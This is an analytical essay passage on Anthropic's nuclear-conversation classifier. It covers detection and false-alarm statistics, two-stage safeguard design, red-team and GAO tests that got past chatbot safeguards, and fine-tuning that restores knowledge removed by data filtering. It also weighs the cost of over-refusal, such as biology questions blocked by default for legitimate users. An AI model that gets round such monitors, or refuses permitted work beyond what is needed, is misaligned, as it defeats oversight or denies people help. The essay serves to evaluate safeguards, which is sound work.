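The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts that the classifier missed as harmless conversations it had wrongly flagged, but Axios later corrected the article.

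Anthropic didn't publish the mix of prompts, but anyone can work it out from the three percentages. If p is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.948p + (1 − p) = 0.962, so p = 0.038/0.052 ≈ 0.73.

About 73 per cent of the test set was therefore concerning. (Because Anthropic rounded its figures, the true share could be anywhere from 71 to 75 per cent.) With 300 prompts, the results would have looked approximately like this:

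| | Labelled concerning | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The overall accuracy of 96 per cent, which made the headlines, is the least useful of the three numbers because it depends on the mix of concerning and benign prompts. A useless classifier that labelled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73 per cent on this test. If only ten conversations in a million were concerning, an equally useless classifier that labelled everything as benign would score 99.999 per cent.

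Zero false positives is also less impressive than it sounds, because the classifier had only about 80 chances to make that mistake. Suppose it really flags a fraction f of benign prompts. The chance that it would get 80 in a row right is (1 − f)⁸⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

(1 − f)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.037.

At the 95 per cent confidence level, the test results are consistent with a false positive rate between zero and about 3.7 per cent. The detection rate, which was measured on more prompts, is between roughly 91 and 97 per cent. Both ranges assume that the prompts were a fair sample of what people might ask, which is doubtful because a company generated them from a few examples.

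The detection rate also applies only to queries about nuclear weapons, so it isn't evidence that the classifier would detect questions about how to disperse radioactive material.

### When almost nobody is dangerous

Concerning prompts made up nearly three quarters of the test, but they are presumably a tiny fraction of real conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 conversations in a million are concerning and that the classifier detects 94.8 per cent of them. The number of false alarms then depends almost entirely on the false positive rate:

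| False positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | About 10,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | About 1,000 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.01 per cent | About 100 | 9 or 10 | About 1 in 12 |

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm, the first row would take one person more than 800 hours, or about five months. A hundred false alarms would take about a day. Reviewers who see a thousand harmless conversations for every real one will probably start to skim. Lowering the false positive rate from 1 to 0.01 per cent can therefore make a useless tool usable, but a test with 80 benign prompts can't distinguish between those rates. To show a rate below 0.01 per cent at the same confidence level, the classifier would have to judge about 30,000 benign prompts without a mistake.

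The table may be too pessimistic, because it applies the same rate to every conversation. Most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear subjects, and a classifier is unlikely to flag them. If 2,000 of the million conversations touched on nuclear subjects and all the false alarms came from those, a 1 per cent rate would produce 20 false alarms and a 3.7 per cent rate would produce 74, which one reviewer could easily handle.

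Anthropic could answer much of this question by publishing the share of real conversations that the classifier flags. Misuse is so rare that this share would nearly equal the false positive rate, and publishing it would disclose nothing about weapons.

### What happened with real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already testing it on some of Claude's traffic. It found that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the artificial ones. The classifier raised false alarms over news from the Middle East, so its false positive rate was not zero after all, but Anthropic did not publish the new figure.

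A second system corrected these mistakes. It reviews several flagged conversations together, a process Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, and it recognised these as harmless discussion of current affairs. The extra context presumably helped because a single question about a country's nuclear weapons is ambiguous, but a large batch of similar questions in the same week probably comes from people following the news. The system could also dismiss a dangerous conversation that is grouped with harmless ones. Anthropic gave no error rate for this step.

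The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know it was active. This is better evidence than the artificial test because nobody had written those prompts with the classifier in mind. But professional testers may be blunter than a careful attacker, and Anthropic did not say how many of their prompts the classifier missed.

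Conversations that the classifier misses are hard to count because they look like all the others. Some airports deal with the same problem by sending staff through security with dummy weapons. Anthropic could likewise plant a known number of test conversations in its traffic. If it planted 200 and the classifier caught 180, the company would know that the classifier was missing about one in ten, at least of that kind.

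A false alarm matters less when a classifier only monitors conversations, as Anthropic says this one does, than when it blocks them. Monitoring takes reviewers' time and somewhat reduces the user's privacy, but the user still gets an answer.

### A cheap screen and a careful one

Anthropic uses a related idea in its main system for blocking dangerous requests, including those about CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic, the first version made the model 23.7 per cent more expensive to run and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version with two stages. The first stage uses very little compute and checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. If the activations look suspicious, the system passes the exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier that checks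 both the request and the answer.

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it escalates suspicious exchanges rather than refusing them. It escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05 per cent. In a million requests, that would be 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so more than 99 per cent of escalated exchanges went ahead. Over the same million requests, the earlier system would have refused about 3,800 more than a model with no classifier. The new system adds only about 1 per cent to running costs, because the expensive classifier runs on so little of the traffic.

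Two stages have a disadvantage too. If the first stage misses a dangerous exchange, the second never sees it. Suppose each stage catches 95 per cent of the dangerous exchanges it sees. Together they would catch only

0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90,

or 90 per cent. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive, even if that means escalating a lot of homework. The second stage also gets the hardest cases. An inspector's question about enrichment that looks suspicious to one classifier may well look suspicious to the other.

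When misuse is rare, even a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent can mean that most refusals are mistakes. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 requests in a million, and if only 10 of the million were dangerous, at least 490 of the refusals would be mistakes. However, the 0.05 per cent figure covers every subject the system screens, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for nuclear requests.

Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the new system over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. That is a strong result, but the company had recruited the testers. Refusals alone do not establish that a product is safe. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office got past four leading chatbots' safeguards in 2026 tests involving conventional attacks, although the auditors agreed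 that they had run too few trials for statistical significance. According to FedScoop, Anthropic told the auditors that it assumes any single protection can fail and therefore uses several.

### What over-refusal costs

A developer can catch more dangerous conversations by making its classifier more sensitive, but it will then block more harmless ones. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent instead to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Anthropic knew that this would frustrate legitimate users, but thought that a misused answer could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would delay the whole model by weeks or months.

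In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's training rules and retrained it, and in the company's tests these fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. By Anthropic's revised standard, most of the original fallbacks were unnecessary. The company expected fewer interruptions for people who wanted to understand their symptoms, interpret lab results or learn biology, and better support for healthcare professionals. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology and toxicology to the weaker model, so Anthropic does not consider it usable for professional biology research.

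OpenAI made a similar choice for cybersecurity. The safeguards on its GPT-5.6 Sol model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they can also hinder ordinary users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

For most nuclear questions, falling back to a weaker model is much better than refusing to answer. A student who wants help with radioactive decay will get the right answer from almost any current model. A hospital physicist checking a patient's radiation dose might also manage with a weaker model, but a delay or an arithmetic mistake could matter more than it would for the student.

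Too much caution would mainly hurt inspectors, whose job is to prevent nuclear weapons from spreading. They need some of the same knowledge as someone who wants to misuse an enrichment plant, so a classifier is especially likely to flag their questions, and a weaker model is especially likely to get them wrong.

If one flagged conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, blocking all of them is worthwhile only if stopping that one does more good than refusing the other 999 does harm. The average benefit of blocking a dangerous conversation is far smaller than the harm of a nuclear explosion, because most people who ask a chatbot about building a weapon could never get the fissile material, and some would find the same answer elsewhere. A developer could reasonably block requests for practical weapon guidance outright and send ambiguous technical questions to a second review.

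Developers could also rely partly on identity checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted people and organisations. The vetting programmes cover the life sciences and will soon cover cybersecurity. A similar programme for nuclear work would be fairly easy to set up for IAEA inspectors and regulators, because their employers can vouch for them. It would be less helpful to students, and it wouldn't stop a malicious insider like the one who sabotaged the Doel 4 reactor.

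### Has anyone else adopted the classifier?

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. More than a year later, no other developer appears to have announced doing so.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026), published five months after the announcement, cites Anthropic's work but lists classifiers only among the safeguards that "could be applied". It also describes substantial uncertainty about which further measures are necessary and which industry should take them. The Forum would have had an obvious reason to mention the classifier if its members had already adopted it.

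Companies may have adopted something similar without saying so. The Frontier Model Forum says on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that it publishes material on this subject only after expert review, because a publication might contain hazardous information or draw attention to a threat. This precaution makes sense for the indicators themselves, but naming the companies that use a classifier would not help an attacker much.

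The tool may also be harder to copy than the spokesperson suggested. Anthropic describes its project as a model for other developers to follow in partnership with the NNSA, so each company might need its own arrangement with the agency and staff to review the alarms. A large developer could manage this. OpenAI already works with the NNSA's three main laboratories and has installed its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, although it says the work is for scientific and technical research. A small company would probably struggle to get the agency's attention.

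### Models that anyone can download

A classifier can check only the conversations that pass through it. A developer can screen every conversation on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, and the developer can't see those conversations. This would still be true if the NNSA gave its indicators to every maker of open-weight models.

Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material by using software to find relevant documents in the training data and remove them before training begins. This filtering deliberately applies the principle behind Khlaaf's objection, as the AI Now Institute summarises it, that a model without nuclear secrets cannot reveal any.

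The best-known test is in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data from which the researchers had removed text on biological subjects that could help someone make a weapon. The models did badly on questions that stood in for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities were unaffected. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this, with 300 million tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of one, so that is the equivalent of about 2,000 books.)

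Later work supports this. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which undoing the filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. In one of these studies, by Rathi and Radford, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models than in smaller ones. That is encouraging, but the largest model in that study had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

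The results for Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, are less favourable. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on the missing genomes and improved some of its risky abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so it is unclear how much protection remained.

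All of this evidence comes from outside the nuclear field, and the Frontier Model Forum still considers it an open question how well filtering works. There are several reasons to expect filtering to be less effective for nuclear weapons. Much of the relevant physics is also reactor physics, so a strict filter would make the model useless to a nuclear engineer, while a loose one would leave most of the science in place. A strong model might use that science to work out some of what the filter removed. It could also read a missing document if a user supplied it, since filtering affects only what the model has memorised.

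A filter that removes dangerous documents from training data could itself be sensitive. A precise list of what to remove would show readers which documents matter, much like the Nth Country Experiment's bibliography, which the government still partly withholds. Developers would have to protect the list or make it too broad to reveal which documents matter.

Filtering looks more promising for the security of particular sites. Very few people need a chatbot to know the layout of a specific nuclear plant, so removing documents that describe it would barely affect ordinary users, and a model can't derive a building's floor plan from the laws of physics. But many models can search the web, and they would find the same documents there. The Forum therefore also suggests that the nuclear industry tighten its information security to limit how much sensitive material is public. That would work against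 every model, including those whose developers have no safeguards, but nuclear operators would have to give up some of the openness that the public expects from them.
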